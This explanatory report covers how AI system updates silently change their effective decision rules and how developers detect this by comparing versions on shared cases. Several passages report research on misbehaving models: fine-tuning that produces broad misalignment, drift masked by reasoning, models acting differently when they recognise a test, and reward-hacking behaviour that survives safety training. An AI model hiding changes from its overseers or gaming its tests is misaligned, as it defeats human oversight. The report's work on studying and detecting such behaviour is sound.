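# Controlling silent shifts in an AI system's effective decision rules across updates

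## How an update can change the rules an AI system applies

An update to an AI system is any change to the version people are using. Developers retrain models on newer data, compress them, rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions, and add or loosen safety filters. Usually the aim is modest, such as better accuracy or lower computing costs. Many of these systems make decisions about people or help others make them. For example, a credit model approves or refuses applicants, and a moderation system removes posts or leaves them up. An update can change how such a system decides particular kinds of cases while its name, documentation and average accuracy stay the same.

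### Stated rules and effective rules

A stated rule is the text in a policy, specification, label or regulation that the system is supposed to follow. The effective decision rule is how the system actually turns cases into outcomes, whether or not that matches the stated rule.

The gap between a model's written rules and its behavior changes from version to version. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations based on that document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The exact ranking deserves some caution because some of the early rise reflects edits OpenAI made to the document after training the older models, and because GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. *How Well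 Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), a separate audit that used a different method, reports that violations of Anthropic's written rules for its Claude models fell from 15.0% in Sonnet 4 to 2.0% in Sonnet 4.6. Both studies found improvement, and their results are also evidence that two models under the same stated rule can behave quite differently.

An AI system can have rules that nobody wrote. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan contrast two ways of automating a decision. A benefits agency can ask programmers to turn its written eligibility rules into code. People wrote those rules, although programmers have to fill the gaps in a vague policy themselves and may change the policy while coding it. With machine learning, developers choose something to predict, such as the grades of past students,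 and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the predictions fit the examples well.

Training keeps whatever pattern fits the data. A model that learns to grade essays from teachers' past marks may do well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, because good writers tend to use it. The rule "rare words earn marks" would then decide grades, even though no teacher adopted it and no document contains it. Retraining can strengthen, weaken or replace that rule without anyone editing the grading policy.

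### Where an update can act

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed AI systems into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer.

The model layer is the weights. Developers change them by retraining on fresh data, as when a lender adds last year's repayments, or by fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training for a special purpose such as medical triage. They also compress them, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed a small reward model, which scores competing AI answers so that other software can pick the better one. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark went from 88.41% to 88.38%, which most engineers would read as no change. Yet 119 of its 2,985 decisions flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to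 right.

The system layer is everything the developer builds around the model, and changes there leave the weights alone:

- **Prompt.** On 14 May 2025 an unauthorised edit to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced.
- **Threshold.** Meta has credited a fall in mistaken removals partly to requiring more confidence that a post breaks its rules before taking it down, as the R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports. To take invented numbers, a post with an 80% score comes down under a 75% threshold and stays up under an 85% one, though the model and the written rule are the same.
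- **Filters.** Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI models, and OpenAI's own programming interface does not, so one model can give different results through the two channels.
- **Routing.** A service that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model can move the dividing line. Some questions then come under the cheap model's effective rule.
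- **Tools.** An assistant that gains web search may start answering questions it used to decline for lack of information.

A company's public chatbot and its API can carry the same model name while running different versions, prompts or filters, so someone who tests the API cannot be sure that the chatbot behaves the same way. A provider can also switch models in the middle of a session.

Updates are also harder to notice when a model's name stays the same. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots, which are versions of a system that do not change after release. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Software that called this name on the first and last days would have reached different models without any change to its own code.

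A silent update changes behaviour without a public notice tied to a named version and date. A new filter that the provider never announces is therefore silent even if the weights are untouched, while a completely new model with a dated notice is not. DeepSeek did publish release notes, but the Grok edit began as a silent update. The Decoder (2025) dates xAI's statement explaining the edit to 16 May, two days after the change and after the bot's remarks about violence against white South Africans had caused an outcry.

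### Two versions with the same accuracy

Some rule changes are deliberate, but those that are side effects are harder to control. The simplest cause of these is that models with similar accuracy can decide individual cases differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx and colleagues (2019) studied records of criminal defendants from the debate over COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one made a different prediction for over 17% of the people in the data. Training can produce any of several such models, depending on details like the random starting point.

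Some arithmetic gives the limits. Suppose an old and a new version each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases with 90% accuracy, so that each makes 100 errors. On a yes-or-no question, two versions that disagree cannot both be right, nor can they both be wrong. Every flip is therefore an error by exactly one of them:

flips = errors of the old version + errors of the new version − 2 × shared errors

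If both versions are wrong about the same 100 people, no decisions flip. If their errors are statistically unrelated, about 10 will coincide and about 180 decisions will flip. If their errors fall on entirely different people, 200 of the 1,000 decisions flip, and accuracy is still 90%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) proves that the share of decisions that flip can never exceed the sum of the two error rates. In the paper's example, accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, and anywhere from 1% to 19% of decisions could flip.

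The flips need not be spread evenly. Suppose the 1,000 cases are loan applications, and 250 of them come from one district where half the applicants would repay. The old version refuses 100 people in the district who would have repaid. The new version approves all of them, but also approves 100 people there who will default. Neither version makes any other mistakes.

| | Old version | New version |
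|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all 1,000 applicants | 900 | 900 |
| Correct decisions, 250 district applicants | 150 | 150 |
| Approvals, 250 district applicants | 25 | 225 |
| Approvals, other 750 applicants | Same people | Same people |

All 200 flips are in the district and go from refusal to approval, so the lender now approves nearly everyone there after refusing nearly everyone before. If the update ran in the opposite direction, the district would lose almost all its credit. Even a check of accuracy by district would miss this change, because accuracy there is 60% both before and after the update. The change is visible only in the decisions themselves or in a count of approvals by district.

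Real updates are usually milder than this worst case. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on 95% of a dataset and then on all of it. Across three datasets on income, credit and mortgages, 0.7% to 2.9% of decisions flipped. Doubling the training data flipped 4.2% to 5.8%. In a type of network designed to estimate its own uncertainty, the doubling flipped up to 12%. At the lowest of these rates, 7,000 of a lender's million applicants would get a different decision.

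Uneven effects on groups also occur in real models. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with 50 compressed versions of them. On two tests with fixed answer options, 13–14% of responses changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. In the compressed versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about people described as short fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%, changes that would mostly cancel out in an average over the two groups.

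### How new data moves a boundary

A typical classifier scores each case and compares the score with a cut-off. Cases that score exactly at the cut-off form the boundary between approvals and refusals. New training data changes the weights, which changes the scores, so cases close to the boundary end up on the other side.

Shewale and colleagues quantified this for compression, which disturbs the scores in a similar way. A case's margin, *m*, is the distance between its score and the boundary, and σ is the typical size of the disturbance. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, the chance of a flip is Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A case one σ from the boundary then has about a 16% chance of flipping, and a case two σ away about 2%. In all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method they tested, at least 89% of the flips came from cases within two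 σ. But the formula is a rough guide. It predicted too many flips in all of these combinations, and for language models acting as judges, it sometimes predicted far too few, because those models also reversed decisions with wide margins.

Updates can disturb scores at random, but new data can also push them in a consistent direction. For example, a lender might add a year of data in which many restaurant owners defaulted. The model has no field for restaurant owners, but it does have fields for irregular monthly income and business accounts, so training lowers the scores of applicants who have either. A freelance nurse with a perfect repayment record now falls below the cut-off. The update improves predictions about recent defaults, as the lender wanted, but it also makes the rule harsher for freelancers, which no one at the lender asked for.

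Some flips can be anticipated before an update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also trained several equally good models on the old data and noted where they disagreed. After the small data update, 73–85% of the flips in their ordinary networks were cases on which those models had already disagreed. After the large update, the share was only 47–68%, so a big change in the data produces many flips that those disagreements do not reveal.

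### Training for one purpose, changes in another

A large language model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on a narrow task can also change behavior that seems unrelated.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, whose latest published account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, with no comment or explanation. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did so in 0% of cases, while the newer GPT-4.1, given the same training, did so in about 50%. Training on secure code did not have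 this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code.

The main result rests on eight questions and an AI grader, and the authors accept that such tests may not predict practical harm. A follow-up study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. An ordinary product update is also unlikely to train a model on 6,000 sabotaged programs. Still, reading the training data for an ordinary update may not reveal what will change. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even though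 the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666.

A shift like this can also stay hidden until someone changes a setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) took a small model that reasons before answering and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning without changing the weights, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Here, doing so would itself be an update, and it would expose a change that an earlier update had made.

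### Changes in the world, the system and the policy

Suppose a lender's approval rate drops from 60% to 50% in a month. A recession may have lowered applicants' incomes, in which case the system is applying its old rule to different people. An update may have changed the system, so the same applicants would now get different answers. Or managers may have raised the required score to reduce risk. That would be a policy change made through software, as when US immigration authorities altered their detention tool in 2017.

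People confuse these because they can all produce similar monthly totals. Running last month's applications through both the old system and the current one separates the recession from the other cases. If the decisions match, the applicants have changed and the rule has not. Systems that give varying answers to the same question need a statistical test for this comparison. The comparison doesn't show whether a rule change was deliberate, because a raised threshold and a botched retraining both change decisions. Establishing that requires finding out whether anyone with the authority to change the rule decided to do so, and when.

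One of these events can also lead to another. A recession produces new repayment records, the lender retrains its model on them, and the model's decision rule changes. Calling this "drift" obscures the fact that people chose to retrain the model and release the new version.

### Why a better rule still needs notice

A shift in the effective rule may well be an improvement. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that compression barely changed the accuracy of a small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, from 43.31% to 42.87%, while its rate of biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points. That drop may be good news, but a model can also give fewer biased answers by declining to answer more often, including where it should answer, and users who depend on those answers would want to know. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023)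 notes that developers want updates to turn wrong answers into right ones, but that even these changes may lead users to see the system as unstable and stop trusting it.

The people subject to an AI system's decisions have a stronger claim to consistency than its users, for whom it is a matter of comfort. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that inconsistent decision-making treats similar people differently merely because they applied at different times, and prevents them from planning. Someone who spends a year paying down debt to meet a lender's old rule has wasted some of that effort if the new rule gives more weight to something else. In the loan example, the old version refused 100 creditworthy people in the district, all of whom the new version would approve. They have no reason to apply again unless the lender tells them that the rule has changed.

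## Comparing two versions on the same cases

A lender can tell applicants that its rule has changed only if it knows about the change. The most direct way to find out is to run the same cases through the old and new versions and compare the decisions, ideally before the new version goes live. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made this kind of comparison from outside OpenAI, using the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether the same numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

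A developer controls both versions, so they can be more thorough. They freeze both versions, build a set of cases, run the old version on it twice and the new one once, score the answers, test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and report them by type of case.

### Freezing both versions

Freezing a version means recording every part of the system that an update can change, along with settings such as how long the model may reason. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) by changing only the model name in each request. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates, the document search or the documents themselves change.

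Both versions should run on the same machines, because hardware can affect a model's answers. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the chip and the order of operations, so a language model can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling switched off. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, put about 25,000 benchmark questions to an unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the run flipped 1.3% of the scores. Changing the serving software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped 2.4% to 2.8%.

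Customers of a hosted model often cannot freeze any part of it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tested several Claude models through Anthropic's website, which shows a model's name but not its exact version. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the difference.

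### Choosing the cases

Only a random sample of ordinary traffic lets you estimate how many people an update will affect, but it will contain few rare cases. If one application in 300 comes from a guardian acting for someone else, a sample of 600 will contain about two, which is too few to learn much from. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that a tiny average loss may fall entirely on rare cases with severe consequences, and recommend sampling those cases separately.

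Borderline cases, which the old version decides narrowly or inconsistently, are more likely to flip, so a test made up of them finds more flips for the same money. Kübler and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B each of 12,032 exam questions ten times with a little randomness. Its answers to 5,604 of them were always right or always wrong. Dropping those questions nearly halved the set but kept 86% and 89% of the flips caused by two forms of compression. The missed flips were on questions where the old version had seemed consistent, and a developer may well want to know about those.

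How well this works depends on the task. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether an old model's low confidence in a correct answer predicts that an update will break it. They measured how often the broken answer had the lower confidence in random pairs of one broken and one intact answer. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 74–84% across five updates on a multiple-choice exam, but 44–64% on a set of programming problems. None of the other signals they tried worked in every case either.

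Public benchmarks may contain few borderline cases for the strongest models. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks for questions that at least one of their three models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. In three of the best known (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval), only 7–27% of the sampled questions qualified. A set full of borderline cases, however, exaggerates the flip rate, so a developer should not quote its result as the share of customers affected.

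A matched pair is two cases that differ in one fact. Suppose two loan applications are identical except that one applicant has a salary and the other is a freelancer who earns the same total irregularly. If the old version approves both and the new one refuses the freelancer, irregular income now counts against applicants more, at least for applicants like these. Matched pairs miss any fact that nobody thought to vary. They can also be unrealistic, since real freelancers differ from employees in more than one way.

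Contested trade-offs are cases where two legitimate aims conflict, such as a graphic war video that breaks a rule on gore but is also news. Test designers tend to leave these out because graders cannot agree on a correct answer. Kaplan, for example, kept only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. But a change in how a system balances two aims is a change of policy, and the developer can measure it without knowing the right answer. If the old version removed 20 of 50 such videos and the new one removes 40, the new version gives more weight to the rule on gore. Whoever is responsible for the policy can then judge whether that is an improvement.

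These methods all depend on someone anticipating what might change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) studies tools that look for differences automatically. In one approach, a language model reads both versions' answers and describes how they differ. With improvements, this approach performed about as well as one based on features inside the model. The description may be wrong, so the developer still has to test it on new cases.

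### Running the old version twice

Many language models give varying answers to the same question, so some of the difference between any two runs is noise. Running the old version twice measures that noise, because no update happened between the runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave an unchanged model 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks twice. The two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of the tasks.

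Two runs are enough to estimate the overall noise, but not to identify which cases changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each and compared the results with a single run per version. The single runs showed 329 flips, of which 83 were within the noise. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the models' success rates had really changed. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would remove most of this noise. Xu and Wu used 50 runs per question, a total of 135,000 requests for 900 questions and three models.

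Repeating each question helps most when both versions answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates noise in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

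### Scoring the decision that counts

If the output is "approve" or "refuse", scoring takes no judgment. In more complicated systems, the developer should score the final decision instead of an intermediate step. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines upgrades to the search component that finds passages for a language model to read. When a new component missed a relevant passage that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in only 15–21% of cases. The model had already been getting most of those questions wrong.

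The scoring rule can also determine whether a comparison shows a notable change. Xu and Wu found that scores on a test of following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol when they required the exact format, but by 0.04 points when they tolerated small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might never notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. Both scores are therefore worth reporting.

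### Flip rate and net change

Suppose a lender runs *N* cases through both versions, and *b* of them change from approval to refusal while *c* change from refusal to approval.

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *N*

net change = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

The flip rate counts everyone whose decision changes. The net change is the shift in the refusal rate. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, follows from a formula that Kübler and colleagues derive:

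standard error = √[(flip rate − net change²) / *N*]

For example, of 600 cases, 30 flip from approve to refuse and 12 the other way.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (30 + 12) / 600 | 7% |
| Net change | (30 − 12) / 600 | 3 points towards refusal |
| Standard error | √[(0.07 − 0.03²) / 600] | About 1.07 points |
| 95% interval | 3 ± 1.96 × 1.07 | About 0.9 to 5.1 points |
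| Minimum detectable change | 2.8 × 1.07 | About 3 points |

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, detecting a change half as large would take four times as many cases, or 2,400.

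A 7% flip rate on its own may be noise. Suppose the old version always gives the same decision on 516 of the 600 cases and picks between two outcomes at random with equal odds on the other 84. Two runs of this unchanged version would differ on about 42 cases, which is also 7%. Real models can be this inconsistent. Kaplan notes that in the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

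Two runs of the same version should differ equally often in each direction, so about 21 of the 42 flips should go each way. A split as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 0.8% of the time, so the imbalance is evidence of a shift. This is McNemar's test (1947). Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they are looking only for losses of quality, but the calculation here covers both directions because a decision rule can become harsher or more lenient.

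Balanced flips are not always noise, however. If an update refuses 21 more freelancers and approves 21 more pensioners, the net change is zero. The second run of the old version shows how many flips to expect from noise alone. If the two old runs differ on 2% of cases, but the old and new versions differ on 7%, the extra flips need an explanation even if they balance.

Kübler and colleagues advise against judging an update by its flip rate. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of scores, but the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 0.79 points. Their advice is sound for an engineer who wants to know whether quality fell, but it is less helpful to people subject to the decisions, because each flipped score is a case that came out differently. Even the version that lost no accuracy flipped at least three times as many scores as reruns of the unchanged model.

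The flip rate also works with more than two possible outcomes. Abbas and colleagues define the same statistic for systems that can answer, decline, pass a case to a person or authorize an action. The statistic doesn't count changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, so they recommend scoring correctness as well.

Failing to detect a change does not establish that there was none. To show that any change is too small to matter, the developer must set a limit in advance, called an equivalence bound, and the 90% interval must fall entirely within it. In the loan example, that interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the update would pass with a limit of 5 points and fail with a limit of 3. Either way, there is good evidence that refusals rose. The limit is a policy choice, and a developer who sets it after seeing the result can make almost any update pass. Several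 updates that each pass can also add up to a large change.

### Reporting by type of case

An overall score can hide changes in both directions. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed if a model's success rate on it moved by at least 20 points and the move was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but performance got reliably worse on 6% of the questions. On instruction following, the score rose by 1.9 points and performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. These changes are unlikely to be sampling noise, because the method found essentially no changes when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels.

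The losses can cluster in one subject. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on Cacioli's exam, but among the physics questions that could show a change, more showed a decline than an improvement. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because shuffled labels could produce as many losses in total. In Kaplan's work on compression, storing a model's weights in 3 bits lowered quality on a seven-point scale by 0.5 points for English prose and 1.1 points for multi-step mathematics.

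The remedy is to report each type of case separately, but this makes each estimate less precise. If 60 of the lender's 600 cases come from freelancers, and their decisions flip at the same rate as everyone else's, the minimum detectable change for freelancers is about 9.5 points. Reducing it to 3 points, the figure for all 600 cases together, would take 600 freelancers.

More types also mean more false alarms. A developer who tests 20 types at the usual 5% level should expect one alarm even if nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues deal with this by running one test on the total and another on the largest single drop, correcting the second for having picked the largest. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.11 points overall. Chance would produce an overall loss that large about 21% of the time, but a largest drop as big as the one they saw only about 1.4% of the time. The test on the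 total is better at catching a small loss spread over every type.

Chishti and colleagues use such results to decide whether to release an update. In their method, a developer groups tests by risk and sets a pass mark for each group. A coding assistant might have to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and commit no security violations. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, database and login code stayed stable while formatted output varied a lot. They say they set their thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough cases or how many runs are needed.

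### Measuring drift that Kaplan caused on purpose

Kaplan's October 2026 study of drift, discussed earlier, is the most complete demonstration of this kind of comparison. It uses the engineering idea of calibration, which means checking that an instrument reads zero when nothing has changed and responds to a known change.

Kaplan created the known changes by varying the share of harmful medical advice, from none to all, in 6,000 training examples for two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each fine-tuned model then answered 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether it would turn down access or resources that its task did not need. Each question had six wordings. Because different wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, Kaplan counted the 180 prompts as 30 pieces of evidence. Other questions covered accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests.

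For the null test, all 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed by 0.6 points on average, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

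| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the data was harmful, drift was 30.4 points with reasoning off and 1.2 points, too small to detect, with it on. In a separate run with the same share of harmful data, drift was about 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, or about a paragraph or two. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

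The equivalence bounds show how large a change each "no change" result could have missed. With reasoning on, the 75% model was within 2.9 points of the comparison model, inside Kaplan's 5-point benchmark, though Kaplan did not formally fix that benchmark before measuring. With reasoning off, the 25% model also showed no detectable change, but a fall of as much as 9.2 points was still possible.

The models' own randomness accounted for 73–96% of the variation in the self-interest comparisons, and the AI classifier that scored the answers accounted for 2–16%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer. Qwen with reasoning on gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, so 30 questions were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points. For Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, the detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points.

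Kaplan compared the harmful fine-tunes with a model trained on correct advice because harmless training has effects too. Fine-tuning on correct advice cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main results, but they are closer to what an ordinary update does.

An overall score would not have shown the change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the fully harmful version of Qwen scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on self-interest. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main study and found a smaller drop of 12 points, as often happens when a result chosen for its size is tested again.

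Both models are small, and most doses had only one training run. Kaplan also caused the drift deliberately and did not test any provider's real update. The study is good evidence that the method can find a change of known size, but it doesn't show how often real updates cause such changes or whether reasoning hides drift as effectively in larger models.

### How a clean result can mislead

Kaplan argues that an AI judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, because errors it makes equally on both versions cancel out. That holds only for changes the judge can detect. If a judge never detects wrong drug doses, an update that doubles the number of wrong doses will not change the score. Kaplan's classifier for medical answers recognized only 77% of those known to be harmful. The usual remedy is to add a second judge from a different company and have people read a sample. In Kaplan's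 compression study, judges from Anthropic and Google ranked the versions in the same order. But judges trained on similar text may miss the same errors, so human readers are the stronger check, though more expensive. Their sample must include cases that did not flip, because a change the judge missed will not show up as a flip.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. Answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than the others, which is mildly reassuring about accidental drift but has no bearing on a model that hides a change deliberately. One defense is to draw cases unpredictably from real use, for example by copying live requests to the new version without showing customers its answers. This raises privacy problems, and people have to score more of the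 answers because real requests don't come with correct ones. Another defense is to read the model's internal state, which requires access that outsiders rarely have.

Finally, a case set loses its value if it becomes a training target. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went through further safety training on chat-style prompts. Its answers to chat tests then looked fine, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Developers can cause a milder version of this without training on the test. In the workflow that Chishti and colleagues propose, a failed update may lead to a revised prompt and another round of testing, and after enough rounds the prompt will suit those particular cases.

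Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The permanent set catches old failures that return, and the fresh set shows whether good results extend beyond familiar cases. Someone has to write and score new cases for every update and keep them from the people who build it. The old version must also answer the fresh cases, because otherwise a lower score caused by harder cases would look like a decline in the model. The developer therefore has to keep the old snapshot usable after its replacement is ready.

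## Finding out which rule changed

Comparing two versions of a system shows which decisions changed, but not why. Suppose a city uses an AI system to approve or refuse applications for home-care visits. After an update, the system refuses 30 people whom the old version approved. Staff read the 30 files, notice that every applicant lives alone, and guess that living alone now counts less toward approval.

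The guess is useful because it names a fact and a direction, so anyone who can run both versions could show that it is wrong by finding people who live alone and get the same decisions as before. Nobody could check a statement like "the update refines the assessment of social circumstances". A complete statement of the change would also give its size, the kind of applicant it affects and the two versions compared.

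### Two rules that explain the same flips

The 30 applicants also all have an adult child living nearby, so the rule "a child nearby now counts against applicants" explains the flips just as well. The difference matters to the city because the first rule takes care away from isolated people, while the second shifts work onto families.

To settle the question, staff need cases where only one of the two facts is true, since both are true of everyone in the 30 files. If living alone counts for less, the new version should also refuse more people who live alone and have no child nearby. If a child nearby counts against applicants, it should refuse more people who live with a spouse and have a child nearby. If neither group's decisions change, the new version may be penalizing only the combination.

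### Changing one fact at a time

Staff can create such cases by editing real ones. They turn 500 applications into matched pairs, one copy with a child nearby and one without. Both versions of the system then decide every copy. In each version, a fact's weight is the approval rate with the fact minus the approval rate without it.

In the old version, adding the child turns 35 approvals into refusals and 15 refusals into approvals, so the weight is (15 − 35) / 500, or −4 percentage points. In the new version the counts are 95 and 5, which gives −18 points. Staff repeat the exercise for three other facts.

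| Fact (invented data) | Weight in old version | Weight in new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | +22 | +21 | −1 |
| Adult child nearby | −4 | −18 | −14 |
| Fell in the past year | +17 | +18 | +1 |
| Has dementia | +30 | +29 | −1 |

Living alone counts for about as much as before, but having a child nearby counts against applicants much more, so the staff's first guess was wrong. The 95% interval for the change in the nearby-child effect runs from about 9.5 to 18.5 points, even if the calculation treats the two versions' results as unrelated. With this much noise, the test would reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 2,300 applications.

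The weight for living alone stayed steady, which is also evidence against the combination rule. That rule would have lowered this weight too, unless few of the 500 applicants had a child nearby. Testing all four combinations of the two facts would show whether the system uses the combination rule. The number of tests grows quickly as more facts are included, because the number of combinations is the product of the number of values each fact can take, as *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) notes of its own test cases. Ten yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 copies of each application. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) uses a standard shortcut that covers four two-valued factors with 8 combinations instead of 16. With this shortcut, the joint effect of one pair of facts can be indistinguishable from that of another pair, so it would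 be a poor way to test the combination rule.

Software can now suggest facts to vary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a few applications and propose facts that might affect decisions. It then wrote versions of each application with the fact added and removed, and another model discarded proposals whose edits changed anything else. Across seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, the method recovered known effects of race and gender and found some effects that earlier manual work had missed. For example, QwQ-32B favored job candidates with better Spanish by 4 points.

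The way an edit expresses a fact affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4 favored women in hiring by 2.8 to 5.1 points, depending on how the edits indicated gender, for example through pronouns or first names. Both versions of a system should therefore decide exactly the same edited cases. Weights can also change when the model's scoring stays the same. A fact only alters the decision for people near the cut-off, so raising the cut-off can change every weight in the table. If the system produces a score, staff should also compare each fact's effect on the score.

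### Fitting a simple rule to each version

While matched cases test facts that a person or program has already flagged, a surrogate model searches all the recorded facts together. It is a simple model, often a short decision tree, trained to reproduce the system's decisions, whether or not they are correct. The city's staff would fit one tree to the old version's decisions and another to the new version's.

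The old tree might approve everyone with dementia, approve others if they live alone and have fallen in the past year, and refuse the rest. If the new tree differs only in also requiring people without dementia to have no child nearby, that extra condition may be the rule change.

A tree only approximates the system, and its fidelity is the share of fresh cases on which the two agree. Suppose each tree has a fidelity of 92% and the update flipped 7% of 2,000 fresh applications, or 140. Each tree then gets 160 decisions wrong, which is more than the number of flips, so the trees could differ for reasons unrelated to the update. If they disagree on 120 applications and only 60 of those are real flips, half of the change they show is false and they have missed 80 of the 140 real flips. Staff should report the share of false changes and the number of missed flips alongside the fidelity of each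 tree.

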